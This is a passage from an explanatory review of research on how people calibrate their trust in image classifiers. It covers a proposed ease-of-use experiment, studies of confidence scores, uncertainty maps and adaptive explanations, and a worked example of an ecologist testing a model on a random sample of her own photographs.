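Some experiments have varied one aspect of ease of use while keeping the answers comparable. Efendić and colleagues varied response speed for predictions, and Tan and Nov varied it for chatbot replies. Neither study tested image labels or other things that make a model easy to use, such as having nothing to install and no settings to choose.

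A more direct test is the experiment outlined in the previous section, which compares an easy version of a model with one that takes an hour to set up. Suppose researchers randomly assign people who can recognise common woodland animals to two groups. One group types a single line that labels a folder of 200 photographs. The other installs the software, selects the weights, prepares the images, runs the model and converts its raw scores. Both groups get the same spreadsheet, in which 160 labels are right and 40 are wrong.

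The experiment could then continue in three steps:

1. Before seeing any labels, the participants estimate how many of the 200 will be right.
2. They have 20 minutes to open any photographs they like and correct the labels. They earn a small bonus for each correct label in the final spreadsheet, so mistakes cost them something.
3. They estimate the model's accuracy again and fill in a trust questionnaire.

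The researchers would record which photographs each person opened, how many of the 40 wrong labels remained and how many right labels the person had changed. Invented results might look like this, if people open photographs at random and correct 90% of the wrong labels they see:

| Average result | One line of code | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels expected at the start | 180 | 164 |
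| Photographs opened | 50 | 90 |
| Wrong labels remaining | 31 | 24 |

The first group would overestimate the model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the second by 2. The first group would also check less and keep more wrong labels. Together, these results would be strong evidence that ease of use had caused overtrust and overreliance.

If both groups had instead expected 164 labels to be right, but the first group had opened fewer photographs, ease would have reduced checking without increasing trust. If the first group had expected 160 and the second 140, ease would have raised trust to the correct level, and the longer procedure would have led to undertrust.

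The longer procedure takes more effort, but it may also teach people about the model. Someone who prepares the images may notice that the software crops their edges, and someone who selects the weights may read the list of animals the model can identify. If that group trusted the model less, the reason might be what they had learned. The researchers could separate the effects of effort and information by adding two more groups. One would read a page with the same information before using the single line. The other would do an equally long series of steps that taught them nothing about the model, such as moving files and waiting for downloads. Comparing groups with the same information would isolate the effect of effort.

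Tiredness could also distort the results. People who have just spent an hour on installation may not feel like opening photographs, which would hide any reduction in checking caused by the single line. To account for this, the one-line groups could spend the same hour on an unrelated task. If some people gave up on the installation, those who remained might be more patient or more skilled than the average person in the other groups. The researchers should help anyone who gets stuck and include everyone in the analysis, even those who don't finish the setup.

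It would also be useful to repeat the experiment with a worse model that gets only 120 of the 200 labels right. People's second estimates should then be lower, because they will have had a chance to see its mistakes. If the estimates fell less among those who used the single line, ease would have made their trust less responsive to the model's quality. This would apply Jacovi and Miller's test of whether trust is warranted.

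The experiment would need many more people than the food-tracking study. Suppose individual estimates of accuracy have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points between two groups. With the usual significance level of 0.05, each group needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (15 / 5)² ≈ 141 people

Four groups would therefore require about 560 people. If the researchers cared only about differences of 10 points or more, about 35 people per group would be enough.

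The researchers could add a chat version, in which people upload the folder and ask what the animals are. The chat window would have to pass the photographs to the same classifier and return the same labels. If the researchers used a multimodal model instead, the accuracy and wording of the answers would change along with the ease of use, and nobody could tell which of these changes had affected trust.

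An experiment with random assignment and a fixed set of photographs would not show whether ease also affects who uses a model or how many photographs they label. To find out, researchers would have to follow real users for months before and after a model became easier to run. They could record who starts using it, how many photographs each person labels and how many of those they open.

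## What helps users match their trust to accuracy?

Researchers have tried several ways to keep people from accepting wrong labels from image models. A remedy can reduce overreliance by making people more suspicious of every answer, which may do more harm than good. In the earlier example, the ecologist at first disagreed with the model on 30 of 100 photographs. She switched to its label in 18 of the 20 cases where it was right and 8 of the 10 where it was wrong, and finished with 80 correct labels. If a warning made her switch half as often in both cases, she would accept 4 wrong labels instead of 8, but she would finish with 75 correct labels instead of 80 (60 from the photographs where they had agreed, plus 9 and 6 from the rest). If she accepted only 4 of the wrong labels but still switched in the 18 cases where the model was right, she would finish with 84.

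### Confidence scores that are too high or too low

Confidence scores can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if the right answers get higher scores and people know how to read them. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the scores are misleading. In the first experiment, 126 people named the city shown in photographs of New York, Chicago and San Francisco, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and then answered again. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers so that 70% were right for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

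After 10 practice photographs, only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI recognised that its scores were too high, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that they were too low. The three groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. Participants then labelled 30 more photographs without learning which answers were right.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers explained beforehand whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also learned the correct answer after each practice photograph and the AI's accuracy at the end of the practice. The table shows the results of both experiments. "Misuse" means adopting wrong advice and "disuse" means rejecting right advice. Li and colleagues count these in their own way, so comparing the groups is safer than reading the figures as the overreliance and underreliance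 rates defined earlier.

| AI's average confidence | Explanation and feedback | Recognised that the scores were off | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from advice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 29% | 30% | 83% | 6.5 |
| 60% | Yes | 76% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 |
| 70% | No | Not applicable | 28% | 73% | 11.9 |
| 70% | Yes | Not applicable | 29% | 73% | 12.5 |
| 80% | No | 26% | 41% | 73% | 7.2 |
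| 80% | Yes | 74% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 |

Most people who received the warning understood it. They could have subtracted about 10 points from each of the overconfident AI's scores, but instead they treated the AI much as participants in the first experiment had treated the underconfident one. They followed wrong advice less often but also rejected correct advice more often, and their accuracy did not improve significantly (p = 0.62). The warning lowered their average rating of trust in the AI's predictions to 4.4, compared with 5.2 without it, although the AI was right just as often.

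The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two experiments, so other differences between the groups may have affected this comparison. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback. The well-calibrated AI's scores matched its accuracy only on average, so they did not necessarily help people find its mistakes.

### Scores adjusted to how people read them

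Li and colleagues conclude that developers should correct the scores themselves. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a correction changes what people do. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers and saw predictions of whether borrowers would repay. Each person judged 20 cases and learned the outcome after each.

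Correcting the scores reduced the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but people's decisions hardly changed. The correlation between the predictions and people's ratings rose slightly for rain and fell slightly for loans.

Nizri and colleagues then adjusted the corrected scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk by Kahneman and Tversky, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. A common formula for the perceived probability w(p) is

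w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With γ = 0.71, the value Nizri and colleagues took from a survey of Americans, a stated 90% feels like about 79% and a stated 10% like about 17%. Their software applied this formula in reverse, so it showed a true probability of about 80% as roughly 90%.

With this adjustment, people's decisions followed the predictions significantly more closely than with calibrated scores alone, but they did not say they trusted the system more. A display can therefore change reliance without changing stated trust. The researchers did not measure how often people were right to follow the predictions, so the study does not show that decisions improved. The adjusted scores are also deliberately miscalibrated, so a displayed 90% would mislead the ecologist if she took it literally.

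Another version of the system showed similar probabilities but paired them with random outcomes. People gave it the lowest trust ratings and followed it less closely than the adjusted system. They could apparently recognise worthless predictions when they saw the outcomes, but someone who never opens her photographs doesn't see whether the predictions were right.

Earlier studies described by Nizri and colleagues suggest that confidence scores alone may do little to improve people's decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that the scores helped people calibrate their trust but did not by themselves improve joint decisions. Barbosa and colleagues showed people class probabilities for pictures of animals, some of them hard to tell apart, and found no significant improvement. The probabilities sometimes made people more sceptical. In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, however, people made more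 accurate decisions when an AI overstated its confidence. Overstating confidence could help when people would otherwise reject too much good advice, but it would do harm if the advice were poor.

### Pictures of uncertainty

A picture might be easier to understand than a number. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) tested Unsupervised DeepView, which draws a map of a whole dataset. Each point represents an image, and the map marks images as uncertain if the model has low confidence in them or if someone could easily alter them to fool it. Examples of certain and uncertain images, here handwritten digits, appear beside the map. Of the 196 participants, 96 saw only accuracy figures and 100 also saw the maps.

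The maps did not significantly change people's satisfaction with the explanations (p = 0.25) or their trust in them (p = 0.93). Ingram and colleagues likewise found no clear benefit from the confidence displays they tested.

When people saw maps of two models with the same accuracy figures, they placed more trust in the one with fewer uncertain images. Newen and colleagues take this as evidence that the maps help people calibrate their trust, but whether they do depends on what people looked at. When asked, 36 said they had used the number of uncertain images, and 29 said they had used whether the labels on individual images made sense. Counting uncertain images could favour an overconfident model, so looking at individual images is a better check. For example, an ecologist's model probably gives useful uncertainty scores if it is uncertain about foggy photographs and certain about clear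 ones, but she should be suspicious if it is uncertain about a deer in full daylight.

Participants rated imaginary products and never decided whether to accept an answer, so the study cannot show whether either display helps people reject wrong answers. The maps also took more effort to understand, and some participants found the coloured background confusing.

### Telling people about a model's limits

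People might trust a model more appropriately if they knew its weaknesses before using it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied this with 418 people in the UK and an AI that looks for skin cancer. Each person judged 15 cases. For each case, they saw a picture of the skin, a melanoma score, a heat map of the areas that influenced that score, and a reliability score based on how closely the picture resembled the AI's training images.

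The researchers varied the introduction. One group saw no example predictions, and three others saw two examples each: both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

The fifth group's average trust in individual predictions was about 6 points out of 100 higher than that of the group with no examples. It did not differ significantly from that of the group that saw the same mix of examples without the explanation, which is the fairest comparison. The 6-point difference may mean that explaining a weakness makes a system seem more trustworthy, perhaps because people appreciate the honesty, but it could also come from the examples. The introductions made no significant difference to scores on a general trust questionnaire after the researchers accounted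 for people's existing attitudes and knowledge.

Whether the extra 6 points improved calibration depends on which measure of the AI's performance is used as the standard. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with six measures, including the AI's accuracy and the share of melanomas it found. For trust in individual predictions, the fifth group differed significantly from the group with no examples on only three of the six comparisons.

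Ventura and colleagues also conclude that the cases people saw mattered much more than the introduction. The set of 15 cases accounted for about 31% of the variation in the distance between people's trust and the AI's performance, and the introduction for another 3%. Part of the sets' larger share comes from how the distance is calculated. If everyone rated their trust at 70 but the AI was 60% accurate on one set and 90% on another, the distance would be 10 points for one set and 20 for the other. The sets would then explain all the variation in distance, even if nobody had noticed that the AI's accuracy differed. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

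Calibration did not clearly improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants did not learn the correct diagnoses. They also made no decisions that depended on the AI, so the study provides no direct evidence about overreliance.

### Answering first and pausing

People who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's have their own answer to compare with it. In the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, this was one of several techniques that reduced overreliance but made the interface seem less useful. Ventura and colleagues add that answering first can improve the joint performance of people and AI, which would mean that people don't just reject advice indiscriminately.

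Later evidence is less clear on whether it helps to answer before seeing the AI's advice. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, answering first made no clear difference to accuracy. Everyone in Li and colleagues' experiments answered first, yet those with the overconfident AI still adopted a good deal of wrong advice.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether a pause helps people who have already given an answer. They used the same procedure as with the doctors described earlier, but this time people with university degrees answered school science questions with an AI's help. In one group, anyone whose trust was above 8 out of 10 had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the next piece of advice before giving a final answer. This reduced overreliance at those moments and improved accuracy. In another group, people with low trust saw a message for 10 seconds saying that the AI was "thinking"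 before its advice appeared. This had no clear benefit, perhaps because they had no advice to think about yet.

Srinivasan and Thomason see the pause as an extension of Buçinca and colleagues' result. Their study did not test whether answering first helps, since every participant did so.

If the ecologist answered first for every photograph, she would have to label all 40,000 by hand, which takes about 67 hours. A 10-second pause on each would add about 111 hours. Both techniques are more practical for a sample, or for photographs where a mistake would matter most.

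### Help that depends on the user's trust

Srinivasan and Thomason also adapted explanations to people's trust. The AI added a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. They tested this with the science questions and with doctors making diagnoses, with 20 to 30 people in each group.

When trust was low, the supporting explanations reduced underreliance by 13–31% and increased the accuracy of final decisions by 10–19%, depending on the task. When trust was high, the reasons for doubt reduced overreliance by 10–23% and increased accuracy by 8–20%.

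The researchers also added the overreliance and underreliance rates together. Random switching gives an expected total of 100%, so a lower total means people are better at telling right advice from wrong. The supporting explanations reduced the total by 9–38% and the reasons for doubt by 19–36%. Of the remedies so far, this one has the best evidence for helping people tell right answers from wrong ones.

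Explanations were generally less helpful when everyone saw them every time. For the doctors, constant supporting explanations lowered accuracy. The timing of an explanation therefore seems to matter as well as its content. However, the main comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust, and the explanations may have changed who reached those moments, so people with low trust in one group may have differed from those in another.

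The method also pushes people towards the middle of the trust scale, whether or not that matches the AI's accuracy. The AI in these experiments was right 64–71% of the time, so a trust rating of 9 was probably too high. If a classifier were right 99% of the time, a rating of 9 might be well calibrated, and constant reasons for doubt could make the ecologist reject correct labels.

The software also has to know the user's current trust, which Srinivasan and Thomason could not estimate accurately without asking. Their participants rated their trust after every question and had to wait 15 seconds whenever they saw a supporting explanation. They also learned the right answer each time, but the ecologist uses the model because she doesn't have all the right answers.

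### Teaching people how models fail

An ecologist who understands why a model makes mistakes may be able to predict where it will make them. If she learns that it was trained mostly on daytime pictures of animals, she has a reason to check its labels for night pictures more carefully.

Haritz and colleagues propose a teaching method in which students first sort picture cards of animals by hand, then draw their rules as a decision tree, and finally write them as a program. Students begin with an existing example, change it, and then create their own. They also have to explain the system's behaviour, including the effects of its training data. After doing this, they should see a mistake as the result of particular choices.

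They contrast this with common teaching practice. In a review they cite, 69 of 89 school activities on supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples) let students use a model but not change how it worked. Such activities resemble running someone else's model in nine lines of code.

The approach is plausible but untested, as Haritz and colleagues acknowledge. Their most relevant evidence is an experiment by Chiang and Yin. As Haritz and colleagues describe it, a short lesson on machine learning led participants to rely on models that performed well and hold back when the output was uncertain or flawed. Other studies they cite found that knowing more about AI made people trust it less, which doesn't mean their trust was more accurate. The tutorial that He and colleagues tested helped some people but made others rely on the AI less appropriately.

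Teaching users takes hours or weeks, but what they learn applies to more than one model. The ecologist cannot use that knowledge to work out how accurate a particular model is on her heath.

### A test on 200 of one's own photographs

People who run a pretrained model themselves can measure its accuracy, but even professionals do not always look for the right problems. For *Faulty or Ready?* (2023), Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues interviewed 18 people with at least three years of machine learning experience and asked them to decide whether an imaginary vision model was ready for use. The participants followed no standard procedure, overlooked certain kinds of failure, and mostly did not know the testing tools that researchers had developed.

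A basic test needs no special tools. The ecologist chooses 200 of her 40,000 photographs at random and labels them without looking at the model's answers, so that they don't influence hers. At six seconds each, the labelling takes 20 minutes. Before comparing her labels with the model's, she should write down how accurate she expects the model to be.

Suppose the model is right on 160 of the 200, or 80%. Another random sample would give a slightly different figure, so she needs a range. The Wilson method includes every accuracy p that is reasonably consistent with her result:

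|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 200)

This gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 85%. The model has therefore probably mislabelled between 6,000 and 10,400 photographs in her full collection. If she had expected 90% accuracy, she overestimated it by at least 5 percentage points and perhaps by 16.

The Wilson method is particularly useful for small samples and for results near 0% or 100%. If a model labelled all 20 photographs correctly, the simpler formula used earlier would give a margin of error of zero, while the Wilson method would give a more realistic interval of 84% to 100%.

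The sample must be random because mistakes often cluster. The first 200 files in a folder may all come from one camera during one sunny week, and the photographs that look most interesting may be unusually easy or hard. Random selection gives every photograph the same chance of being included, so day and night pictures appear in roughly their true proportions. If the cameras take long bursts of the same animal, she should choose at most one photograph from each burst, because the interval is calculated as if all 200 photographs were independent.

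An overall figure of 80% may correct the ecologist's trust in the model, but it does not tell her which labels to reject. For that, she can divide the results into groups:

| Photographs | Tested | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 160 | 140 | 87.5% | 81–92% |
| Night | 40 | 20 | 50% | 35–65% |
| All | 200 | 160 | 80% | 74–85% |

She now has good reason to check the night photographs first. If she learned only the overall figure, she might distrust all the labels equally and spend most of her time checking the day ones. She should repeat the test when she moves the cameras or updates the model.

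### Extra photographs for rare species

She can learn little about rare animals from a random sample of 200 photographs. If 1% of the photographs contain a wildcat, she can expect two in the sample, with a 13% chance of none (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). To get 50 wildcat photographs by random sampling, she would need to label about 5,000.

She can learn more by sampling the model's alarms separately. In the earlier example of 10,000 photographs, the detector raised 590 wildcat alarms, of which 95 were right. If she checks 100 of the alarms and finds 16 wildcats, she knows that most of the alarms are false. If she also checks 200 of the 9,410 other photographs and finds no wildcats, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is still 1.9%, so up to about 177 of those photographs could contain one. She therefore cannot rule out that the model misses most of the wildcats. To find out how many it misses, she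 needs extra photographs known to contain wildcats, ideally from similar cameras and places.

She cannot simply add the two samples together. The model was right on 216 of the 300 photographs, or 72%, but the sample contains far too many alarms. Giving each group its true weight produces a very different figure:

0.059 × 0.16 + 0.941 × 1.00 ≈ 0.95

### What a software library could do by default

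Many users will not run such a test unless the software prompts them. Balayn and colleagues mention UMLAUT, a tool that warns developers about their settings while they train a model. A library of pretrained models could give similar warnings to people who only run the models.

The program could decline to answer when the confidence score is low. Suppose 50 of the ecologist's 200 test photographs have scores below 0.6, and the model is wrong on 25 of these and on 15 of the other 150. If the program printed "unsure" for those 50, 90% of the remaining labels would be right. In the full collection, she would have to label about 10,000 photographs herself, which would take 17 hours instead of 67. Declining to answer would remove many wrong labels even if she got no better at recognising them. But she might then assume that every label the program did print was correct, and the library would still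 need labelled photographs from her to choose a suitable threshold. None of the experiments described here tested a classifier that declined to answer.

It could also warn about unfamiliar images, for example by measuring how far they are from the training images, as TrustMix does. Unlike Li and colleagues' general warning, this one would appear only for some photographs, so it could help the ecologist decide which to check. Ventura and colleagues showed people a reliability score of this kind, which sometimes conflicted with the prediction. In one case, the melanoma score was 98 out of 100 but the reliability score was only 11. Every participant saw the reliability scores, so the study cannot show whether they helped.

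A third default would be a local test. When someone runs a model on a large folder, the library could show the user 200 randomly chosen photographs without labels and ask them to label each one. It would then report the model's accuracy by camera and time of day, along with the main spreadsheet. Users might click through the test carelessly, and the mandatory checkpoints in CoSLR illustrate that a compulsory step does not guarantee careful checking. None of these studies tested this default either. Li and colleagues came closest by reporting the AI's accuracy after 10 practice photographs, but did not break it down by type of photograph.

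Researchers could give half a group of ecologists the ordinary library and the other half a version with the built-in test. If the test works as intended, the second group should open more of the night photographs and correct more wrong labels without rejecting more right ones.
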